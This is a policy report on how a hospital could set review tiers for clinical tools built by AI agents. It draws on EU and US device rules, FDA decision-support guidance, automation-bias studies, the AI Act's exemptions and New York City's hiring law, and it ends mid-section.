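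The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament's public health committee approved a version that keeps most of the Commission's text, with some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the full Parliament would vote in December. Member states' governments must also agree to a text before it can replace the current Rule 11.

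### Classes by device type

The United States relies less on general definitions. The FDA sorts devices into narrow types and gives each type a class. For example, soft contact lenses for daily wear are one type, and those for extended wear are another. Classes I, II and III cover low-, moderate- and high-risk devices. Most medical software enters the market through the class II route, in which the maker compares it with a similar device already legally on sale. The maker therefore has less need to argue about whether the program "informs" or "drives" a decision.

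This method works badly for products without a predecessor. As Pew Charitable Trusts' *Facilitating Medical Device Innovation* (2012) explains, the law automatically put any novel device in class III, however low its risk. Since 1997, makers of such devices have been able to ask the FDA for a lower class through the De Novo route.

A hospital could copy the American method by listing common types of tool and the review each one needs. Unit converters might need none, while dose calculators would go to a pharmacist. Staff could use the list quickly and would probably agree on most answers. But agents can build tools that fit no listed type, and if all of these went to the top tier by default, reviewers would soon have more work than they could do.

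### What happened when the FDA lowered the class

The FDA has sometimes moved whole device types to a lower class, which makes it possible to test what review achieves. Rogers studied 12 types that moved from class III to II, including soft contact lenses, and 56 that moved from II to I, including ventilator tubing. Rogers measured how patents, new products and reports of serious harm changed after each move, and compared this with the change in similar types that kept their class over the same years. The three comparison groups were types with similar earlier figures, types that treat similar conditions, and types that the FDA moved only later.

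When devices moved from class III to II, patents and new submissions to the FDA more than doubled, from a small base of about eight patents and one submission a year for each device type. The least experienced firms responded most, which suggests the cost of review had been keeping them out. Rogers found no clear overall change in serious harm, although the preferred estimate pointed to more hospitalisations.

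The move from class II to I more closely matches the EU's line between IIa and I, because it removes outside review from most devices. Patents rose by an estimated 62%, but the increase was not statistically significant in Rogers's preferred comparison. Prices of medical procedures that use the devices fell by an estimated 32%. That estimate covers only 15 of the 56 types and relies on a language model to match devices with procedures. With matches made by human coders, the fall was less than half as large.

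More surprisingly, hospitalisations linked to the devices fell by 61–71% compared with what Rogers would otherwise have expected. Deaths may also have fallen, but they were already rare, at about one every five years for each device type. Rogers's main explanation is legal liability. FDA clearance had given makers a defence in court, and losing it gave them more reason to prevent injuries. In support of this, safety improved most among large companies, which have more to lose in a lawsuit, and did not improve after a later round of deregulation in 2015, when makers had no such defence to begin with.

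*Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, by the Brookings Institution economist Matthew Fiedler, questions the safety data in an earlier version of the study. It points out that the FDA's database started with reports from hospitals and other providers in 1991, then added reports from distributors and volunteers in 1993 and from manufacturers in 1996. The 56 types moved to class I after 1996. Counts of serious events were low before then, so the similar earlier trends in the two groups of devices are weak evidence of how the groups would have compared once more reports came in.

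In a later version, Rogers divides the number of events by the number of procedures, where the data allow it, and finds a similar fall. This accounts for changes in how often doctors used the devices, but not for changes in who reported problems. The 2015 result does not settle the matter either, because safety should not have improved that year whether the earlier improvement came from liability or from the expansion of the database.

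Even if the safety result is right, it applies to devices the FDA had chosen because their risks seemed low. Fiedler doubts that the findings for class III would apply to other devices in that class. Rogers also finds that the effect on safety depends on how long a type of device has existed. The estimates suggest that moving a type from class III to II stops making it less safe after about 30 years on the market, and from II to I after about 63. These ages are rough because they come from straight lines fitted to few cases, but a calculator a nurse made this morning is far younger than either. Rogers's study is good evidence that heavy review deters new products, especially from newcomers, but poor evidence that new, agent-built tools would be safe without review.

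### Why one large step causes trouble

The vague boundary between informing and driving a decision, which caused IMDRF trouble with its own examples, had no direct legal consequences in 2014. It matters little under the current EU rule, because software on either side usually needs review by a notified body. If legislators amend that rule to return some software to class I, the boundary will determine whether anyone outside the company examines a product. COCIR calls this turning "a soft guidance concept into a hard legal fault line".

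Small details could then become important. COCIR points out that IMDRF's definition of informing is unclear on whether software must both offer options and bring information together. If it must do both, a program that gives a single conclusion counts as driving, and so does most current software. Makers could also influence the classification by how they word the intended purpose. COCIR would drop the distinction between informing and driving and ask instead whether a health professional oversees the output.

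Better definitions help, and so does a smaller difference between the duties of each tier. If a hospital has two tiers, one with no review and one that requires forty hours of it, a nurse who describes a dose calculator as "showing" a dose rather than "recommending" one might save forty hours. The hospital would also spend forty hours reviewing each harmless tool it put in the upper tier, so it could not practically choose that tier in every doubtful case.

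If four tiers require zero, two, ten and forty hours of work, the wording that separates the lowest two tiers changes the requirement by only two hours. Staff would have less reason to argue about that wording or hide the tool, and choosing the higher tier when in doubt would add little work. Two hours is far too little to validate a dose calculator fully, but it is enough for a pharmacist to ask who will use it and try it with a child's weight.

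## Deciding which tools to leave out altogether

Even a two-hour review is too long for a tool that counts the weeks between two dates, so a hospital whose staff build tools every week needs a written rule for which ones nobody has to review. The most detailed model comes from the United States, where the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 removed five kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device. The law's text on govinfo lists software for running a health facility, for encouraging a healthy lifestyle, for keeping patient records, and for storing or displaying test results, along with certain clinical decision support software. Clinical decision support software gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient's care, and it is the only one of the five kinds that the nurse's dose calculator might fit.

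### The four criteria

Decision support escapes device regulation only if it meets four criteria, all of which concern what the maker intends the software to do:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives the professional recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
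4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

Much depends on how the FDA interprets these phrases. Its current interpretation is in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance dated 29 January 2026 that is not legally binding.

The FDA reads the criterion on inputs broadly. A photograph counts as a medical image if the software analyses it for a medical purpose, even if it was taken for another reason. A pattern means repeated measurements, such as a heart trace, and the FDA also counts genetic sequences as patterns. Blood pressure readings from separate appointments generally don't count. Software that interprets an image, signal or pattern remains a device even if a doctor checks every result.

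Medical information means the kind of facts that clinicians discuss with each other or with patients when making a decision, such as symptoms, test results and discharge summaries. Its relevance must rest on "well-understood and accepted sources", such as guidelines and textbooks. In RAPS's *Legal expert*, the lawyer Brad Thompson objects to the 2022 version of this requirement. The law mentions clinical studies and guidelines as examples of medical information, and he says the FDA turned those examples into a limit.

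Under the third criterion, software may influence a professional's decision but may not replace or direct their judgement. A ranked or unranked list of options qualifies, but a single specific diagnosis or treatment does not. Nurses and pharmacists count as professionals. Software that makes recommendations to patients or their families is a device.

To allow independent review, the maker should identify the software's users, patients and inputs, explain in plain language how it reaches its recommendations, and describe the data and studies behind it. The output should also show when patient data is missing or unexpected. Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion because the FDA thinks a professional is unlikely to have time for such a review. The FDA also expects urgency to worsen automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

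Whether the FDA regulates a program can depend on how well the program explains its recommendations. Consider two programs that rank treatments by the outcomes reported in a database of clinical studies. The FDA does not regulate the one for chemotherapy drugs, because it gives the doctor the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The FDA regulates the one for depression treatments because it does neither. A bad choice of chemotherapy could easily do more harm than a bad choice of depression treatment, but the criterion is only whether the doctor can check the ranking.

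It is less clear how an AI model could meet this standard. At a public briefing in March, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that software built on a large language model may qualify if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis for its recommendations. *Regulating Information as Medicine* (2024), a conference abstract, identifies a lack of criteria for deciding when an AI tool is explainable enough for such a review.

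The exclusion applies to each function of a product separately. If a product combines an excluded function with a regulated one, the FDA doesn't regulate the excluded function but may examine how it affects the regulated one. This partly fixes the weakness in IMDRF's rule for modules, which ignores such effects.

### How one feature changes the result

The FDA gives several pairs of example programs that differ in a single respect. In one pair, the first program predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks, from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not intend to regulate this program. It does intend to regulate the second, which predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, because a doctor would not have time to consider the basis for the prediction. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*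 that the agency never says how long the prediction period must be for a program to be left unregulated. At the March briefing, an official said only that some software predicting harm within 24 hours could still be left unregulated.

Back pain is a similar case. A program that recommends either conservative treatment or a surgeon for chronic low back pain is not a device, but one that does the same for acute pain after an injury is a device.

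Whether a blood glucose program is a device can depend on its input. A single laboratory result is medical information, and a program may combine it with a diagnosis of pre-diabetes to suggest follow-up options without being a device. A program that reads a continuous glucose monitor every 30 minutes and warns the doctor of low blood sugar is a device, partly because the readings form a pattern.

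The FDA accepts that measurements fall on a continuum from single to continuous. In its examples, a program that interprets a hospital patient's blood chemistry once a day can be exempt, while one that analyses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings cannot. Frequency doesn't fully explain the line, because the FDA also treats a series of troponin tests over 24 hours as a pattern, even though there may be only a handful of results. (Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases.) According to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the new guidance does little to show where a set of readings becomes a pattern.

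In the last pair, one program uses a radiologist's written findings to draft a summary and suggest a diagnosis, and the FDA does not intend to regulate it. If the program also analyses the image, it is a device. Both versions might suggest the same diagnosis, but in the first, an expert has already interpreted the image. Similarly, a nurse who types a patient's heart rate into a calculator has at least seen the number. If an agent later connects the calculator to the bedside monitor, nobody has to look at the readings, and the calculator would no longer meet the criterion on inputs.

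### What changed between 2022 and 2026

In a 2019 draft, the FDA proposed taking seriousness into account by using the two IMDRF factors, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*. It would have applied enforcement discretion to software that only informs care for non-serious conditions, meaning it would have announced that it would not enforce rules that may legally apply. The final guidance of September 2022 no longer used the IMDRF framework as its foundation, as Cooley's *FDA Latest Twist on Digital Health Oversight Brings Big Shift* (2023) reports.

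The FDA's 2022 guidance was also strict, treating software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list, scored a patient's risk of a specific disease or supported an urgent decision. Medtech Insight's *CDS Final Guidance Draws More Criticism, This Time From Congress* reports that Senator Bill Cassidy accused the agency of having "disregarded" Congress's intent. In BioWorld's *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software*, Thompson objects that the law contains no test of urgency.

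In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its position without asking for public comments. It still holds that software that gives a single recommendation fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency will not enforce the device rules. The policy now covers several programs that score a patient's risk, including one that estimates the risk of death within 90 days and one year of a lung transplant.

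The FDA also moved urgency from the third criterion to the fourth. The guidance first appeared on 6 January, and the 29 January version removed leftover references to urgency from the discussion of the third criterion. The practical effect is small because software must meet all four criteria, and Covington concludes that the overall approach to urgent decisions has not changed. But the fourth criterion is a more logical place for urgency, which matters mainly because it leaves no time to check. Neither version defines an urgent decision.

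Covington argues for allowing single recommendations. Under the 2022 guidance, developers seemed to need a list of options even where good practice supported only one. Adding worse options is no safer than giving a single good recommendation, and it may give a hurried doctor more chances to choose badly. According to National Law Review, former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb and others worried that developers would limit what their products could do to avoid regulation.

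The main criticism is that the FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate", as Covington, National Law Review and ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* all point out. This gap is serious because the software's job is often to decide which options are appropriate. If the software wrongly rules out every treatment but one, its maker may sincerely believe that it qualifies.

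The FDA's examples add to the confusion. One program recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and history, although doctors can often choose among several suitable antibiotics. Another drafts a whole treatment plan for cognitive impairment, based partly on the patient's preferences. At the March briefing, an official said that software giving one risk score can benefit if "providing a single risk score is clinically appropriate". But whether one number is a suitable form of output is a different question from whether a patient has only one suitable treatment.

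Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but they warn that risk scores and likely diagnoses may endanger patients if nobody has validated them properly. They add that the FDA can later withdraw its discretion. ArentFox Schiff advises makers who rely on that discretion to keep the kind of documentation they would keep for a device.

The ward's calculator might well benefit. It uses typed numbers, not signals, and a nurse is a health professional. It gives one specific dose, which fails the third criterion, but there is usually only one right answer for a given drug, weight and formula. To meet the fourth, it would have to show its formula and inputs, and staff could not use it for emergencies. The FDA also has a separate policy for simple calculations that clinicians make routinely. Medmarc's *FDA Stands Its Ground on CDS Guidance*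 reports that the agency does not enforce device rules for these, partly because people can do them by hand. The calculator could therefore reach an American ward without any outside review, even though IMDRF's grid puts it in category III when staff use it for sick children.

The FDA uses almost the same insulin calculator example as IMDRF but, unlike IMDRF, treats the decision as urgent. It regulates the software for that reason and because the patient uses it. The FDA seems to have the better argument, since a person about to eat has little time to review an algorithm.

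### The exemption for wellness products

Whether a wellness product is left out depends mostly on its stated purpose. The law excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle if it has nothing to do with a disease. As Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) explains, the FDA uses its discretion to give similar treatment to hardware, and to products that link a healthy lifestyle with a lower risk of certain chronic diseases. For example, a maker can say that healthy sleep habits may help reduce the risk of type 2 diabetes, but not that its product treats diabetes.

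The FDA used to regard any estimate of blood pressure as inherently medical, a position it took in a warning letter to a maker of fitness wearables. It abandoned that position in FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a revised policy of 6 January. Sensors may now report blood pressure, blood glucose, oxygen saturation and similar values for wellness uses if they meet six conditions:

- The product does not pierce the skin and is not an implant.
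- It uses no technology, such as a laser, that could endanger people without specific controls.
- The maker does not intend it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease.
- The maker does not intend it to replace a device that the FDA has authorised.
- Nothing in the product or its marketing prompts a specific medical action.
- The product shows values that resemble clinical ones only if the maker has validated them, for instance through its own tests.

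A wristband that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure to someone interested in fitness can qualify to be left out, but a glucose sensor with tiny needles cannot. This is true even if the sensor's maker sells it only for learning how the body responds to food and tells people with diabetes not to use it.

A product may suggest seeing a health professional when a reading falls outside the range for wellness use, but it must not name a disease, call the reading abnormal or give a clinical threshold. Gonzalez and Newberger expect wristband users to be confused by prompts to seek medical advice that give no reason. They also find it unclear how a maker would set a wellness range that differs from the clinical one.

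The bigger weakness is how the FDA defines low risk. A product is too risky if it is invasive, is implanted, or uses technology that could endanger people without specific controls, such as lasers or radiation. In one example, the FDA acknowledges that an exercise tracker may be inaccurate, but does not count this as a safety risk as long as the maker makes no medical claims. Yet someone with high blood pressure may put off seeing a doctor after a falsely reassuring reading. The validation condition reduces this danger, but nobody outside the company has to check the validation before sale. A similar test would exempt almost every agent-built tool, because software without hardware causes harm through wrong outputs rather than physical hazards.

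### Taking an exemption back

Congress gave the government a way to bring some excluded software back under regulation. Under section 520(o)(3) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the health secretary must first find that using a software function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The secretary must then publish a proposed order with the reasons and evidence, allow at least 30 days for comments, and issue a final order. In making the finding, the secretary must consider:

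- how likely and how severe the harm to patients would be if the software did not work as intended
- how far the maker intends it to support a professional's judgement
- whether a professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis for its output
- who will use it, and in what setting

The power covers software for decision support, patient records, and storing and displaying test results, but not administrative or wellness software. A separate provision lets the FDA keep regulating software that meets the legal criteria for class III.

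The government seems never to have used its power under section 520(o)(3). FDA's *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024) lists four guidance documents and one rule that interpret the exclusions, but no order reversing any of them. This evidence is only suggestive, because the list covers interpretations and might leave out an order about a single product.

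The burden of proof may be one reason. *FDA Regulation of Physicians' Professional Speech* (2024), a law journal article, explains that the burden usually falls on the maker, but under this power the government must show that the software is dangerous. If there is no evidence either way, the software stays exempt.

Such evidence is hard to get because makers of excluded software have no duty to report injuries. The FDA acknowledged in its 2024 report that harms may be undercounted for this reason, according to Hall Render's *FDA Requests Input on Non-Device Software Functions and Patient Safety* (2026). The FDA report found more benefits than risks overall. It lists three adverse events for decision support, but McCarty (2024), in *FDA recounts problems with CDS, but no denominator offered*, points out that the FDA gave no information that could be used to calculate a rate.

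The law journal article also accuses the FDA of bypassing this procedure in 2022 by interpreting the criteria narrowly, which would let it regulate many tools without proving that any of them was dangerous. The law's wording gives this argument some support. Before reversing an exclusion, the secretary must weigh, among other things, the opportunity to review the basis of an output, and that consideration would rarely matter for decision support if urgent software never qualified for the exclusion. But the fourth criterion requires that professionals be able to review the basis for a recommendation, and it is reasonable to conclude that they need time to do so.

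A hospital does not have to copy this burden of proof. If it knows who is using an exempt calculator, it could suspend the calculator as soon as someone reports a wrong dose and investigate afterwards.

### Inputs, purpose and checking

The American rules exempt software based on what goes into it, what it is for, and whether its user can check the result. Inputs are the easiest to verify, because a reviewer can often identify them from the code without asking what the builder intended. An agent could search a new tool for image files or a connection to a monitor before anyone used it. But inputs are a poor guide to harm. A wrong answer from the dose calculator could kill a child, even though the calculator needs only a weight and a few other numbers.

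An exemption based on a tool's intended purpose is the easiest to apply, because the maker's own statement largely settles whether the tool qualifies. The same sensor can help a hiker train or a patient manage high blood pressure, and only the hiker's version needs to be exempt. But this exemption depends on people using the product as its maker intended, and on the ward they did so for less than a day.

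Of the three grounds, checking is the closest to what matters, which is whether someone will catch a mistake before it reaches a patient. A nurse has a fair chance of noticing an error if a calculator displays the weight, the dose per kilogram and the multiplication, but not if it displays only the final dose. This ground is also the hardest to verify. An official said at the March briefing that the FDA has no specific recommendations for usability testing to show that professionals can review a program's output. Professionals who can check the output also may not do so, and researchers have studied this gap in experiments.

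The FDA combines all three grounds for decision support, so a tool that fails any one of them loses the exclusion. This makes a wrongful exemption less likely, but the test takes work to apply. The guidance is 27 pages long, and a nurse could easily spend longer deciding whether a small tool is exempt than a pharmacist would spend reviewing it. None of the four criteria directly addresses how much harm a wrong output could do. A hospital that copied them without adding one about harm could exempt a program that ranks chemotherapy drugs.

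## Deciding whether a human check should lower the tier

If a nurse reads each dose from a calculator before giving it, a wrong dose can hurt a patient only if the nurse fails to catch it. For this reason, many rules are less strict for tools whose output a person checks, including the US exclusion for decision support whose basis a professional can check. This makes sense only if reviewers stop wrong answers, and several experiments have measured how often they do.

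### COCIR's proposal

In its April 2026 paper, COCIR proposes that the EU classify medical software by whether a health professional oversees its output, and by how serious the situation is:

| Situation | Without professional oversight | With professional oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa |
| Non-serious | I | I |

Under this grid, an app that patients use on their own to detect melanoma from phone pictures would be in class III, but with professional oversight it would be in class IIa. Oversight would also move an insulin calculator for patients from class IIb to IIa. Software for serious or critical situations would always need outside review, even with oversight, because a notified body still reviews class IIa.

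COCIR's main argument is that a professional who can step in makes harm less likely. It also argues that authorities can inspect oversight by asking concrete questions:

- Does a qualified professional review the output before anyone acts on it?
- Can that professional reject, override or add to the output?
- Does the professional monitor the device's performance, use and misuse over time?
- Is the oversight clinically meaningful, or only a formality?

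An inspector could answer most of these questions by spending a morning on the ward, which is an advantage over arguing about whether software "informs" or "drives" a decision. The last question is the hardest, and COCIR suggests no way to measure the answer.

Another weakness of the proposal is that the class would still depend on the maker's description, because the legal text refers to output "intended to be used" with or without oversight. COCIR makes the same complaint about "inform" and "drive". The proposal also gives equal credit to two very different kinds of oversight. A doctor who must accept or reject every medication dose can stop a wrong one, but a doctor who watches a dashboard for signs that the software's performance is drifting will often learn of a wrong dose only after the patient has received it. COCIR counts the dashboard as oversight even though it says that oversight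 must not be merely retrospective.

The largest reduction for oversight, two classes, also applies in critical situations, where the reviewer may have the least time. The FDA, by contrast, treats urgency as a reason to keep regulating software.

The nurse on the ward is a qualified professional who can refuse to give a dose. If the hospital used COCIR's grid, the nurse's check would move the calculator from class III to class IIa when staff use it for sick children.

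### Doctors given faulty advice

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

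Doctors whose advice contained no planted errors scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given faulty advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The doctor's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages cover all six cases, but only three included faulty advice. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the faulty advice lowered scores by about 28 points per case where it appeared. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the faulty advice may have been larger.

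The trial was small, and half of its cases had errors, far more than a useful tool would produce. It also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether faulty advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* suggests that it is. In its simulated study of 223 health professionals, wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy well below what people achieved without AI advice.

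A newer study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), measured how often doctors give up a correct answer. It recruited 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries. Each answered 16 questions, first unaided. After each answer, they saw an answer from an AI assistant called CORA and the medical sources it cited, rated whether each source supported CORA's answer, and could change their own.

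With help from the assistant, CORA, doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. But when a doctor had the right answer and CORA had a wrong one, the doctor kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time. CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, an older model. A newer one would probably make fewer mistakes, but it would not make doctors any better at spotting the mistakes that remained.

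Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, before language models existed. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the best-known medical experiment, a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI was simulated and wrong unusually often, so the study doesn't predict error rates in a working clinic.

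People who review a tool's output can also reject correct answers. In Chanda's study, when doctors started with a wrong answer and CORA was right, their final answer was still wrong more than a third of the time. Medical Economics reports that many people distrust algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are, and that the effect is strongest among highly trained experts. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone. A human check can therefore add errors as well as remove them, so it is unsafe to lower a tool's tier because of one without knowing whether it removes more errors than it adds.

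### When people caught the errors

Experience helped in most of the comparisons. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans, with and without AI markings. When the AI marked something harmless as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 23% of scans as unremarkable instead of 63%. The very experienced readers' share stayed at 63%. Each group had only 30 readings, and Dratsch's very experienced radiologists did much worse, so experience is better treated as partial protection.

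*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify independently. A nurse can check a dose calculator by multiplying 12 kilograms by 15 milligrams per kilogram to get 180 milligrams, but a radiologist has no such sum for checking an AI's reading of a mammogram. Nurses may therefore catch more errors than the doctors in these experiments did, provided they do the sum, although none of the experiments tested simple calculators.

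Evidence that came with the advice had mixed effects. Doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 decisions when they judged that none of CORA's sources supported its wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a source did. The numbers are small, and the level of support wasn't randomly assigned, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may have been more tempting anyway. Even so, the result suggests that letting a tool supply the evidence for its own answer is a problem, because the evidence may be as misleading as the answer.

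Explanations and warnings often fail to stop clinicians from following wrong AI advice. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians by Jabbour and colleagues. Systematically biased AI reduced the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and images explaining the AI's reasoning did not significantly reduce that loss. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites work on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. A notice on the calculator telling staff to use their own judgement would probably do little to stop them from accepting a wrong result.

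Training did not solve the problem either, since every doctor in the Pakistani trial had taken the AI course. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

It would be useful to know whether people catch more errors if they commit to an answer before seeing the tool's. Chanda's doctors answered first, but the study had no group that saw CORA's answer first. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that tried AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Diagnosis improved in both cases compared with conventional resources, but this doesn't show which order is better for catching faulty advice.

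### Exemptions in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI. It treats systems as high-risk if their uses appear on a list called Annex III, which includes hiring. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires that the maker intend the system to do one of the following:

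- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of something a person has already done
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment that somebody else will make

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, whatever its task.

Only the condition on past decisions mentions human review. The others depend on how small a part the tool plays in the decision. The distinction matters because a person may review a tool's output after the tool has already made most of the decision. For example, a tool might rank 300 job applicants and show a recruiter the top ten.

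The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III*, published in May 2026, address this point. According to Freshfields, human involvement cannot by itself keep a system out of the high-risk tier, because it doesn't change what the system is for. It may still support an argument that the system only does preparatory work. BRCC's *When does AI become "high-risk"?* lists tasks that might qualify for exemption, including summarising documents, improving their formatting and detecting duplicates.

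The AI Act requires human oversight for systems in the high-risk tier, while COCIR's grid treats oversight as a reason to move a tool to a lower class, even though COCIR cites the Act as one source of the concept. The Act's approach seems safer, since a maker can't escape other duties by promising oversight it would have had to provide anyway.

Cuatrecasas explains that, under the draft, a system also loses the exemption if it is part of a larger system, including an agentic one, whose combined outputs materially influence a decision about someone. A similar rule would suit agent-built tools. If another agent takes a dose from the nurse's calculator and enters it in a treatment plan, a doctor who approves the plan may never see the calculation. The guidelines are not binding, however, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that there is no formal timetable for adopting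 them.

A maker can decide for itself that a listed system is exempt, but it must write down the reasons before releasing the system, register the system in an EU database and give the reasons to national authorities on request. An earlier version of the 2026 amendments would have dropped the registration duty, but a provisional deal in May restored it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*.

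The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), left the four conditions unchanged. It kept registration on the grounds that the database remains "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but deleted two items that makers had to enter. It also postponed the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, so nobody yet knows how often makers will exempt themselves or how often they will be wrong to do so.

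### New York City's hiring law

New York City offers some evidence of what happens without such a record. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion in hiring and promotion. Employers who use one must have it independently audited every year for race and gender bias, publish the results and notify applicants.

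The city defined "substantially assist" narrowly. According to FairNow's *What Is the NYC AI Hiring Law?*, the law applies if a tool's simplified output, such as a score, is the only or most significant criterion, or if it overrides a human decision. An employer can therefore decide that the law doesn't apply because its recruiters give more weight to something else, such as interviews, and it doesn't have to tell anyone it has decided this.

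For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites and job listings of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The investigators could not tell whether an employer with no audit report used no such tool, had decided that its tool was exempt, or was ignoring the law, so the study doesn't show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law.

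The city's own inspectors had similar trouble. The New York State Comptroller audited their work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", partly because of how they handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). AI Audits USA reports that the city had found one problem among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations. The city struggled most when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit, according to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has agreed to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations.

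Weak enforcement explains part of this, so New York's experience doesn't prove that every exemption for human judgement will fail. But the city could not find the employers who had exempted themselves, let alone check whether their recruiters really made the decisions. A hospital could avoid this problem by requiring anyone who relies on a human check to record the tool, the reviewer and what the reviewer compares the output with. That would take a few minutes for each tool.

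### When a human check should count

A human check should count towards a lower tier only if the reviewer has enough time, competence and independent information, can reject the output, and has caught errors in a test. Some parts of this proposal have stronger evidence than others. It overlaps with oversight research cited in *From model failure to system harm*. That research found that a clinician's presence is not enough unless the clinician also has knowledge, mental space, authority and a real chance to intervene.

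A person needs time to check the tool's advice before acting on it, such as before injecting a dose. But time alone is far from enough. The doctors in Qazi's trial had an average of more than twelve minutes per case and still followed bad advice. None of these studies varied the time available, so they don't show how many minutes a check needs. A hospital would have to time staff doing the check properly, then see whether they have that much time during a normal shift.

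The person checking has to be competent to judge the particular output. A nurse who has worked with children for years may notice at once that a dose is too high, while a colleague covering from an adult ward may not know what is normal for a child. If the second nurse starts using the calculator, the first nurse's ability to check it should not justify a lower tier for that use.

The reviewer also needs information that did not come from the tool. If the agent built the wrong dose per kilogram into the calculator, the working shown will still look consistent. To catch that mistake, the nurse needs the hospital's drug reference and the child's measured weight. Chanda's results suggest the same need for independent information, since doctors abandoned right answers because of sources CORA had selected.

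Power to refuse means a nurse can set aside the calculator's answer and work out the dose by hand without a manager's permission. Participants in the experiments could disagree freely and without penalty. Staff who have to justify every disagreement in writing might well catch fewer errors than the participants did.

The most important condition is that someone has measured how often the check catches errors, because this tests all the other conditions at once. A pharmacist could give nurses made-up practice cases, not real patients' cases, in which some of the calculator's answers are wrong, and count how many errors they notice. The wrong answers should include plausible ones, such as an adult dose for a large child, as well as doses a hundred times too high. Most answers should be right, because nurses who expect frequent errors will check more carefully than they do at work. The pharmacist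 should also count how many correct doses the nurses reject.

Small tests can overstate how well a check works. Even if nurses catch all 30 planted errors, they could still be missing almost one in ten, at the usual 95% confidence level. If they catch about 65%, as Chanda's doctors did when they already had the right answer, roughly a third of the errors would reach patients. That miss rate might be acceptable for a tool that schedules eye appointments, but it would not justify a lower tier for a children's dose calculator.

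## Spotting tools described so as to stay below the line

A hospital may put a tool in a lower tier because the builder says a nurse checks each dose. Until someone visits the ward, the hospital is relying entirely on the builder's description of that check. It usually relies on the builder to describe the tool's purpose and users too. Regulators depend on device makers in the same way, and they have rejected some of the makers' descriptions. In other cases the maker had a reasonable argument under unclear rules, and the regulator later changed its position.

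### Softer words

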